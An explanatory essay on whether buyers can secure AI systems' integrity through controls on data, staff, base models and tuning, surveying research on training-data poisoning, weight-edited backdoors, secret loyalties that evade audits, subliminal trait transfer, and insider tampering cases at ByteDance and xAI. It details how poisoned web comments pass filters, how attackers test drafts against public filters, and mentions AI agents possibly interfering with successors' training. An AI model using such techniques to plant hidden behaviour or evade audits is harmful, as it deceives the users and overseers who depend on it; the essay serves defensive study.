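# Can Controls on AI Development Guarantee the Integrity of an Acquired AI System?

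## What a buyer of an AI system has to trust

AI integrity means that an AI system is free of secret or unauthorised changes to its behaviour. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a US think tank), takes the idea from information security, which also covers confidentiality (keeping secrets from leaking) and availability (keeping a system running). Integrity matters especially to organisations that buy AI systems instead of building them, because other people made nearly all the decisions that shaped the product. Such a buyer can ask for limits on the data the system learns from, the people who work on it, the existing model the vendor starts from and the training the vendor adds. How well those limits can protect integrity depends on how developers make these systems and on what anyone can find out about a finished one.

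Suppose a government agency wants a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) to read case files, pull out names and dates, and draft summaries for its analysts. The Pentagon is already adopting commercial language models, which learn partly from public text, through a platform called GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. The agency signs a contract with one vendor, but that vendor may have made only the last part of what it sells.

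### From raw text to a delivered system

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI as the product of several stages and sometimes of several developers. In the first stage, data workers and developers collect raw text, clean it, filter out harmful or duplicate items, and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. The text comes from across the internet and is written by many strangers, some of whom may have intended to influence a model's training. Security researchers call it data poisoning when someone places examples in training data to change what a model learns. The agency sees a list of sources and a description of the filters, if the vendor has them. Reading the data itself is impractical because a large model's training set can run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

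A developer with a great deal of computing power then trains a model on that text. Training adjusts the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds, and produces a base model, which is broadly capable but not specialized for a particular task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this stage, pretraining, as often the most demanding in computation and data, so a vendor of document software has good reason to take its base model from another company. The agency learns the model's name and version. It can read whatever the developer has published and download the weights if they have been released, but it cannot go back and observe the training.

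Tuning covers all training after the base model exists. The vendor might show the model good and bad summaries, or pay people to rate its answers. Banerjee and Aarne note that most data for this stage come from private sources, so an attacker generally needs insider access to reach them. They also think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the web. The agency sees almost none of it unless the contract requires the vendor to share it. If the agency then tunes the model on its own case files, its staff and data also need watching.

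Next the vendor packages the model with software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code in a model file can run as soon as a computer loads the file. The agency can address this familiar security problem with existing tools, starting with malware scanners.

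The agency either receives the model's files or sends its documents to the vendor's servers and gets answers back. If it uses the servers, the agency never holds the weights, and without some further arrangement it cannot tell whether today's model is the one it tested last month. Banerjee, in an essay that preceded the report, warns of a "model swap", in which an attacker with access to the deployment systems replaces the legitimate weights with a poisoned version. Precautions about the original model's training data do not protect against this, because the poisoned version was trained elsewhere.

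Much smaller interventions can also work. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes an experiment called Lazarus, in which researchers altered fewer than ten rarely active neurons, small computing units inside the model, without retraining it. The altered model made an AI agent run an attacker's command when a chosen condition was met, such as a change of date, but behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. An attacker would need write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide, so an organisation that builds its own models is equally exposed. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

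### Why reading the product does not settle the matter

Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, which an auditor can read. If a program drops a certain company from every summary, some piece of code makes it do so. Auditors can miss that code in a large program, but a person who finds it can work out what it does. A model learns its behaviour from examples, and training spreads each lesson over a great many weights. The agency could open the file and look at billions of numbers without learning which of them, if any, affect how the model treats that company. Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints" in the final system.

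Inspecting a model's weights can reveal some hidden behaviour. Microsoft's researchers built a scanner that looks for traces of it, tried the scanner on models of up to 14 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and reported few false alarms. The scanner needs the model files and works best when the hidden behaviour is one fixed response. Advanced AI agents could also spot the Lazarus edits when the researchers asked them to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. The agency therefore also needs the product's provenance, which is the record of where its data, code and weights came from and what people did to them.

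Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security firm Exabeam, questioned the case for detection in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He objected that Microsoft had given no operational detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also argued that catching edits researchers made for an experiment does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designed around it. That seems right, and it applies to most detection results in this field.

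### Four kinds of defect

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else's interests. They further divide subversion by sophistication into systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties.

Degraded performance is the most obvious defect. For example, the agency's model might miss dates or take twice as long as it should. Benchmarks and performance monitoring will usually detect this, though Banerjee adds that an attack could degrade performance on real work without lowering benchmark scores.

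Bias is a systematic skew in outputs, for or against a group, a view or an interest, measured against a stated standard. Banerjee and Aarne consider ideological bias, such as a consistent tilt towards the Chinese Communist Party, the least worrying form of subversion because it is the easiest to detect. Such a tilt appears across topics and needs no special condition, so evaluators can find it by asking many politically sensitive questions. This argument holds only if the bias is broad. A model that softened its summaries only in disputes over one mining licence would pass a general test of political balance. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that people disagree about what counts as neutral.

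A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. For example, the agency's model might summarise documents faithfully but leave out a paragraph when a document contains a certain phrase. Banerjee is unsure how much to fear simple backdoors, because testers will probably hit a common trigger before release, and an obscure string affects only the documents that contain it. This is only limited reassurance for a buyer with a few very sensitive files, since an attacker who can get the string into those files doesn't need to affect any others.

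A secret loyalty is a model's concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or body, whom researchers call the principal. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts secret loyalties with overt ones, which a developer documents and which customers and critics can debate openly. In the accompanying summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, secret loyalties vary in how readily they activate, from responding to a single password to constantly searching for opportunities. They also vary in how much freedom the model has in acting on them, from producing one fixed output to doing whatever would serve the principal best. A loyalty that responds to a single password with one fixed output is hard to tell from a backdoor. One that constantly searches for opportunities and does whatever would serve the principal best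 requires a model that can scheme. Banerjee and Aarne judged, when they wrote, that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf but might soon.

All these defects, or something close to them, can also arise unintentionally. Microsoft makes this point about backdoors, saying that "malicious activities or benign failures" can lead to the same conditional behaviour.

| Defect | Someone planted it | Nobody planned it |
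|---|---|---|
| Degraded performance | An attacker poisons the data to make the model less capable | A mistake in tuning makes the model misread scanned forms |
| Systematic bias | Poisoned text tilts the model towards one government's line | The model picks up a skew from ordinary training text |
| Backdoor | A planted phrase makes a coding model write insecure code | A phrase common in training data switches off safeguards |
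| Secret loyalty | An insider trains the model to favour a politician | The model defers to its maker's owner without instruction |

Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a real example of two entries in the last column. Banerjee reports that its training data included posts on X, which were full of material from "Pliny the Liberator", a researcher who publishes ways around AI models' safeguards, and that typing "!Pliny" was enough to remove Grok 4's safeguards. He found no sign that anyone intended this. (The later report describes a deliberate case, in which the same researcher backdoored another model, DeepSeek R1, by placing text in public code repositories.) In July 2025, users also found that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. *A research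 agenda for secret loyalties* includes intent in its definition, so this was not a secret loyalty, but the effect on a user who wanted an independent answer was the same.

Some unintended faults fit none of the four categories. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers tuned models on examples of insecure computer code. The examples contained nothing about values, but the tuned models endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. Strictly speaking, such a fault does not violate integrity, because nobody made a secret or unauthorised change. The agency could receive exactly the model its vendor meant to send, and that model could still be harmful.

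### Who might tamper, and where

Banerjee and Aarne are concerned because governments have adopted these systems so quickly. They cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and figures showing that the potential value of Defense Department AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A single compromised model could distort intelligence assessments, software and policy briefings in many offices at once.

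Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers, because states have the motive, the money and a record of similar operations. Insiders come next. Executives are a special case because they may hold every permission needed to alter a model. The word "secret" in the definition of integrity therefore matters, since a change can be fully authorised inside the vendor and still deceive the customer. Banerjee and Aarne also list terrorist groups, which they think are less likely to succeed, and AI agents that have acquired their own goals and might interfere with the training of their successors. They mostly leave aside ordinary criminals, reasoning that theft and ransomware pay better.

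An attacker can poison the pretraining data without access to the developer, but cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the desired effect. Poisoning the tuning data requires inside access but allows far more precision. Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because such changes leave traces, but their examples, setting weights to zero and adding random noise, are crude. The edits in Lazarus were of neither kind and left ordinary behaviour intact, so a buyer without the original weights has more reason to worry about direct changes than Banerjee and Aarne's ranking implies.

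### What a guarantee would require

A guarantee is assurance that holds for every input and every attacker within stated assumptions. The agency would have to begin by naming the threat, for instance an outsider who can publish web pages but cannot enter the vendor's network. It would then name a property, such as that the model never omits a party to the case from a summary. Write A for the set of attackers under consideration, M_a for the model that results after attacker a has done their worst, and P for the property. The claim is then:

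For every attacker a in A and every possible input x, every output that M_a can give on x satisfies P.

Testing supports a much weaker claim. If the agency draws n documents at random from its normal caseload and the system summarizes them all without failure, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on documents of that kind is below roughly 3/n, or one in a thousand for 3,000 documents. This is useful evidence about faults that appear in everyday work, but poor evidence about a backdoor, because the attacker picks a trigger that the normal caseload does not contain and later puts it into the document they want the system to mishandle. The agency also cannot test every possible input, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 different sequences of just ten tokens.

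Audits can miss a loyalty that was deliberately trained into a model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small and medium-sized models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition. Five standard techniques for questioning a model all failed to detect it when the auditor did not know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the condition. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best single result was a 17% success rate.

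A vendor's promise may entitle the agency to compensation and gives the vendor a reason to be careful, but a vendor can promise in good faith and be wrong, particularly about a base model that another company trained. Microsoft, itself a vendor, writes that no complex system can guarantee that every risk is eliminated. Banerjee and Aarne accept that certainty may never be achieved, so they want the system monitored in use as well as protected during development.

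The four controls a buyer can demand mainly affect A, the set of attackers who could have reached the model. Limits on data address strangers who write for the web and suppliers who sell examples, while limits on people address insiders. The choice of base model determines which earlier developers the buyer has to trust, and limits on tuning restrict what anyone can change afterwards. A control removes an attacker from A only if it fully closes that attacker's route and the vendor actually applied it. A control that only makes the route harder to use lowers the buyer's risk but doesn't guarantee the model's integrity.

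## Controlling the training data

To control the training data, a buyer can ask for a list of approved sources, limits on who may change the data, filters that remove suspicious items, human review of a sample, and a way to trace bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it. Each of these controls lets some bad text through, and how much that matters depends on how much an attacker needs.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

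Earlier experiments gave the attacker a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, which suggested that size protected big models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. The documents were meant to teach the model a simple backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

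The backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. It worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents supplied 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and only 0.00016% for the largest model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, a score that is higher when a language model assigns text a lower probability. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text.

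Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in other experiments. They trained Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples again determined the result. They also tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the backdoor. One possible reason for the pattern is that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could offset the extra clean text in their training data.

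People often quote the figure of 250 documents without mentioning its limits. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are far larger. The backdoors tested triggered simple behaviours, producing gibberish or switching language, and an attacker would usually want something more useful. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives realistic tuning. When they continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

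Follow-up experiments in 2026 filled some of these gaps, although they used smaller models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on data containing poisoned text, then tuned them on clean data into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor, which was meant to make the agent issue an attacker's command, survived the tuning. When poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the more effective of two triggers made the largest model issue the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests.

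Those results required a lot of poisoned data. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts with the less effective trigger. It worked on 20% of prompts at the full rate but on only 1.4% with 2,500 poisoned documents, in a single training run. The full rate was 200 times higher, or roughly half a million documents. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in how agents use software tools, found that small amounts of poison also failed in tuning data. Across 161 tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, even when 750 made up 49% of the data.

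It is less clear whether larger models are easier to poison. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, success rose with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports something closer to the opposite for models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that were taught to prefer one company to its rival, such as Boeing to Airbus. After clean tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Perhaps ordinary tuning data touches on mild preferences often enough to remove them but never contradicts a rule about a rare trigger. On present evidence, a buyer should assume that a few hundred documents can plant a crude behavior, and that a reliable and useful backdoor takes many more.

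### Approved sources

A list of approved sources keeps out text from anyone the vendor has no reason to trust. It works well for tuning data, which a vendor can buy or write in modest amounts, but is harder to apply to pretraining data. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set, and all the documents in two other open sets that Graf and colleagues mention. A vendor that refused open-web text would have little left to train a base model on, so its approved list has to include the web. Approving sources also doesn't remove a skew that sincere writers share.

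A source can also change after someone approves it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses without the content itself, so whoever later controls an address decides what the next developer downloads. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that an attacker could poison 0.01% of one such dataset, the image collection LAION-400M, for about $60. Even reputable sites accept contributions from strangers. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

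Graf and colleagues asked how much planted text would actually reach a training set if someone posted it as comments under ordinary web pages. They broke the question into three steps:

- They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.
- They replaced real comments in the archived copies with planted ones. The software that extracts plain text from web pages kept 71.9% of these.
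- They ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters for form, language and quality, and 5.5% survived.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final set would have to attempt about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

The estimate is somewhat uncertain because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, where defences against bots would stop some comments, and tested only one set of filters. But the same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route for planted text, because the extracted page text doesn't include the body of the ad. The result also suggests that a contract should require the vendor to strip user comments from web pages before training, or filter them separately. That would close the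 comment route while keeping most of the web.

The one reported case of deliberately planted public text reaching a commercial model is Pliny the Liberator's 2025 backdoor in DeepSeek R1, which let users bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne treat it as established, but their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the data included the text. The same words might also have worked on a model with weak safeguards that wasn't trained on them. The case makes it plausible that one person can plant a backdoor this way, but doesn't prove it.

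### Access limits

Once the vendor has collected its data, the main threat is attackers who can get into its storage. Banerjee and Aarne recommend limiting who can modify datasets, requiring more than one person to approve a change, and using storage that nobody can overwrite. They also recommend periodic checks with hashes, which are short strings computed from files. If a dataset's hash is the same in June as it was in January, the data is almost certainly unchanged.

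A matching hash is the closest thing to a guarantee that data controls offer, but it shows only that the data have not changed since January. If the data already contained 250 poisoned documents then, the hash would still match.

The filters also need protection. An insider who swaps a good filter for a poor one can let poisoned data in without touching the dataset, and an outsider who learns how a filter works can write text that passes it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping filters confidential and splitting the work among several teams so that few people understand the whole process. They also propose occasionally planting known bad samples to see whether the filters still catch them. An agency could ask for the results of such tests without learning how the filters work.

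Banerjee and Aarne admit that many of these measures slow developers down. Splitting the teams may even produce worse filters, and it concentrates knowledge in a few people whom everyone else has to trust. Banerjee and Aarne also want extra scrutiny of data from outside suppliers, but concede that suppliers still lack good ways to prove that nobody has tampered with it.

### Filters

Filters are good at catching conspicuous poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two ordinary filters on a standard backdoor dataset whose poisoned examples all contained a made-up trigger word. One filter flagged unusually frequent words, and the other used a language model to judge each example. Both caught every poisoned example. The word filter raised no false alarms, while the language model wrongly flagged about 6% of the clean examples. A monitor that read the training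 data also found poisoned examples in Lamerton and Roger's secret-loyalty experiment.

Draganov and colleagues devised a subtler attack, and none of the 11 data-level defences they tested reliably removed its effect. Unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoors, this attack varied in strength with the share of the data that was poisoned. Poisoning 2,000 examples in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as poisoning 4,000 in a set of 10,000. In most of the tests, every example in the tuning set was poisoned. Someone posting on the web could hardly arrange that, but a data supplier could, so an agency has good reason to ask that no single supplier provide most of the tuning data.

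An attacker could get past even a very accurate pretraining filter by poisoning a tiny fraction of the data. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text and a model that trains on 100 trillion tokens. If 250 poisoned documents must survive, the attacker has to supply 250,000. At the 1,150 tokens per document that Banerjee and Aarne assume, this is about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the training set. At the average length that Souly and colleagues report, 1,680 tokens, it is 420 million, or 0.00042%.

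False alarms add to the difficulty. Suppose the same filter wrongly flags 1% of clean documents, and a set of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. The filter will flag nearly all of the 250, along with 10 million harmless documents. The vendor can delete everything flagged and lose the harmless documents, or have people review the flagged documents first, which means reading about 40,000 for every poisoned one they find.

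Still, the same arithmetic is the best argument for filtering. A filter that forces an attacker to produce 250,000 documents instead of 250 greatly increases the work required and gives website owners, other developers and the vendor many more chances to notice the attack. Many attackers will give up or never start. But this argument holds only if every poisoned document has the same chance of being caught, and an attacker who can test drafts against a copy of the filter will submit only those that pass. Dolma 3's filters are public, so anyone can test drafts against them. A filter therefore adds much less work for a well-prepared state than its accuracy score suggests.

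### Human sampling

An agency might reasonably want people to look at the data. If a fraction p of the documents is bad and an inspector reads n documents chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is bad is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small.

If 250 documents in a billion are bad, the fraction of bad documents, p, is 0.00000025. An inspector who reads a million documents has about a 22% chance of coming across a bad one. The inspector has to read about 12 million for a 95% chance. At one minute each, this would take 200,000 hours, or around 100 years of full-time work.

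The numbers look much better when the poison is more concentrated, as this table shows.

| Data | Bad items | Items to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion web documents | 250 | about 12 million |
| 1 billion web documents | 2,500 | about 1.2 million |
| 1 billion web documents | 500,000 | about 6,000 |
| 100,000 tuning examples | 250 | about 1,200 |
| 1,545 tuning examples | 750 | 5 |

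The last row combines the smallest number of poisoned examples that worked in *SilentCall* with the smallest amount of clean data tested there. So reading a sample is nearly useless against a small attack on pretraining data, but it is practical for tuning data, where a few people could read 1,200 examples in a week.

Inspectors can also focus on the documents a filter has flagged. If the filter from the earlier example has narrowed a billion documents to 10 million that still include nearly all the bad ones, reading about 120,000 of those gives a 95% chance of finding a bad one. Sampling at random from the full billion would require reading about a hundred times as many. This approach helps only if the filter identifies bad documents better than chance.

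All these figures assume that the inspector recognises a bad document on sight. If an inspector would notice only one in ten bad documents, the 12 million becomes 120 million. Gibberish after a strange phrase is much easier to notice than a false claim in a well-written forum post. Draganov and colleagues thought their own poisoned examples looked harmless, although they ran no formal test with human reviewers.

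An inspector can find some of the bad documents without finding the rest. A random sample of 12 million documents would contain, on average, three of the 250 bad ones. If those three share an odd phrase, the vendor can search the whole dataset for it. If they share nothing obvious, the inspector knows the dataset has a problem, but the other 247 bad documents are still in it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

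Filtering and inspection both depend on bad data looking bad to someone who knows what to look for. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an exception, subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" language model a trait, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with cats, and then had it produce something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. When they tuned a second model, the "student", on those lists, it sometimes showed a preference for cats too, even though the lists never mentioned them. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a smaller open model.

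This matters because developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that other models wrote. If the model that wrote the data has a hidden trait, the trait may pass to the agency's model through text that looks innocent, and a filter that checks the text will not detect it. An agency might therefore be wrong to treat synthetic data as the safe choice on the grounds that no stranger on the web contributed to it.

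In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the trait passed from teacher to student only when both had started from the same base model. A buyer can therefore ask for a record of which model generated each synthetic example. Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping such a record and treating data with particular suspicion when it comes from the model under training. Using a teacher from a different model family should lower the risk, but it isn't a guarantee, because Draganov and colleagues' attack worked across families.

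Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a tuning method that saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, saw a trait pass when they tuned all of one model's weights, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued. A vendor that tunes all the weights may therefore face less of this risk, although the evidence is limited.

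Clarke and colleagues' main finding is that clean data can complete a backdoor that other data doesn't create on its own, which is a problem for anyone who checks data one batch at a time. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model tuned on those lists alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction. A student tuned on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else.

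Their explanation is fairly intuitive. In the first dataset, every example has both a list of numbers and the name Michael, so training cannot tell which of the two goes with German. It mostly settles on the lists, and since ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, the student shows no sign of German there. The clean examples show that lists without Michael do not go with German, which leaves the name. A simple regression model expresses this as

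L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where L is how much of the trait appears when someone uses the name in conversation, n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures from 0 to 1 how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the values that Clarke and colleagues use for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. That is near the measured 0% and 72%, but they did not derive the constants independently, so the match is weak evidence for the explanation.

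A similar effect appeared without a teacher model. When Clarke and colleagues tuned two small models on outdated bird names, again paired with the name Michael, at most 10% of the answers to Michael sounded like a person from the nineteenth century. After they added 20,000 modern bird names under other users' names, this rose to 72% and 77% for the two models. The effect also appeared in a small network that reads handwritten digits. They have not tested it in pretraining or with large language models. They also built all the poisoned data themselves, and the effect largely depended on clean data that resembled the poisoned data. When they replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the student never answered in German.

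A supplier's batch can therefore pass every test by itself and still cause problems when mixed with other data. Even if the vendor has tested each batch, it should also train a trial model on the final mixture and test that model. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a supplier's own template, before mixing batches, though they have not tested this. Adding more clean data is not a dependable defence. It made little difference to Souly and colleagues' backdoors, weakened the attack in *Phantom Transfer*, and made Clarke and colleagues' backdoor possible.

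### Tracing a behaviour back to examples

Tracing begins after someone notices the model doing something wrong. If investigators know the trigger and the poisoned documents contain it word for word, as with Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, they can find the documents with a text search. Otherwise they need data attribution, which means trying to estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an unsolved problem, but they are more hopeful about finding the examples behind one known behaviour than about filtering out every kind of poison, because there may not be many behaviours bad enough to be worth searching for.

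Better methods may not solve everything, because it is unclear how to define an example's contribution. One natural definition is how much the model's behaviour would change if the developer retrained it without that example. Suppose an attacker plants 500 documents when 250 would be enough to create a backdoor. Leaving out any one document would change nothing, since the other 499 would still create the backdoor. By this definition, none of the 500 documents contributed to the backdoor, although together they caused it. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the clean examples would have removed the German backdoor, so an investigator could also blame clean data.

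Good records of the training data help even when attribution fails. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to store the web address and collection time of each pretraining document, the model behind each synthetic example, and every filter or edit applied to the data. If a researcher later announces that someone planted text in a group of code repositories, a vendor will need these records to work out whether it used the repositories, which of its models were trained on them, and which customers have those models. It can then train a replacement without the affected data. Keeping the records costs little compared with training, but only the vendor can make them, and only while it is collecting and processing the data. The agency therefore has to put this requirement in the contract before the work begins.

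## Controlling who builds the system

The vendor's staff choose the data, keep the records about it, train the model and load it onto the servers. Any of them could misuse this access, a danger security specialists call insider threat. An outsider who steals an employee's login gains the same access. A buyer can ask the vendor to vet the people involved and to set rules that limit what any one of them can do alone.

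### Who can change a model's behaviour

Many people besides the engineers can affect what a model does. Some write its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each user's message.

| Role | What they could alter | Why others might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collectors and labellers | Training examples, and ratings of the model's answers | A planted error looks like an ordinary one |
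| Training engineers | The mix of data, the training code, the saved weights | Training changes the weights constantly anyway |
| Evaluators | Test questions, scoring, reported results | Dropping a failed test leaves no mark on the model |
| System prompt writers | The model's standing instructions | The change needs no retraining, and users often cannot see the prompt |
| Contractors | Whatever their assignment covers, often data or test code | They may work on their own employer's computers |
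| Cloud administrators | Stored weights, logs, and which model answers requests | Moving and replacing files is part of their job |

A single labeller usually handles only a small part of the data, but a few hundred examples can be enough to plant a crude behaviour. People in different roles can also combine their access. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain a backdoor's trigger, so whoever writes the prompt could activate a backdoor that an engineer had planted months earlier.

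Banerjee and Aarne worry about both junior engineers and executives. Junior engineers work directly with the training code, data and weights, and attract less attention than executives do. Executives have wide permissions, and can often explain unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews meant to catch them. Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents. Vetting offers little protection against a chief executive who oversees the vetting office.

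### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project, as Chen reported in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. The intern was on an advertising technology team. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online services or large language models, and that rumours of tens of millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

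ByteDance later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* reports that the company accused him in an internal notice of tampering with code because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. He repeatedly denied wrongdoing.

TechNode (2024) reported that the alleged tampering took place in June and July. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* cites a Chinese news report that ByteDance's machine-learning team had trouble finding the source of the disruption. The staff therefore seem to have noticed that training was going wrong before they knew why. The public heard about the alleged tampering in October through social media posts.

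ByteDance's statements, as reported in the press, do not explain how an intern could change the code. In an earlier article, TechNode (2024) blamed weak security management and noted that companies often give interns critical roles. If the allegations are true, the most obvious gap was that no enforced rule required a second person to approve changes to training code. The difficulty of tracing the disruption also suggests that the logs were poor. Sabotage that makes a training run keep failing attracts attention, but an intern who had made a model slightly favour one advertiser would have caused no delays to investigate.

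### The changes to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). Users could find the line because xAI let them read the prompt, and xAI removed it after they complained. Babuschkin said this showed that the system was working, but users found the change only after Grok had started following it. VentureBeat reported that a former xAI engineer publicly asked whether staff could change the prompt without review, which, by Babuschkin's account, at least one employee had done.

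Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to questions about baseball, video games and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI also said that the change had bypassed its existing review process for prompts. xAI required review by then, but its systems did not enforce the rule well enough to stop this change. An Associated Press story in Newsday attributes the change to an employee, although Gizmodo noted that xAI's statement only implied this.

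People discovered this change because Grok's strange replies were public. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told the Associated Press that someone seemed to have hard-coded the answer but made it come up far more often than intended. If she is right, users caught the change because its author was careless. The same instruction, limited to questions about South Africa, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

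xAI promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to watch for problems around the clock, as Engadget reported in *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publishing prompts is a cheap and useful control that a buyer can easily request. It reveals nothing about changes to the weights, which nobody can read in the same way.

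A third failure, in July 2025, apparently involved no rule-breaking. xAI said an update to its own code had accidentally given Grok outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours and led to "horrific behavior" for which the Grok team apologized (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). Stricter vetting would not have helped, since xAI did not accuse anyone of acting without permission.

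### What vetting can catch

A background check examines a person's past for problems such as fraud, serious debts and undisclosed ties. It can keep out someone who joins intending to cause harm, or who would be easy to bribe. It cannot detect a grievance that starts after hiring, as ByteDance alleged in its case. Some motives are also too mundane for a check to look for. In a case summarised in OECD's *Engineer Deliberately Deletes 89TB of AI Data, Halting Company Projects* (2026), an engineer in Beijing destroyed a company's models and training data to free up server space for personal use. Backups that the engineer could not access would have protected the company better than more screening before hiring.

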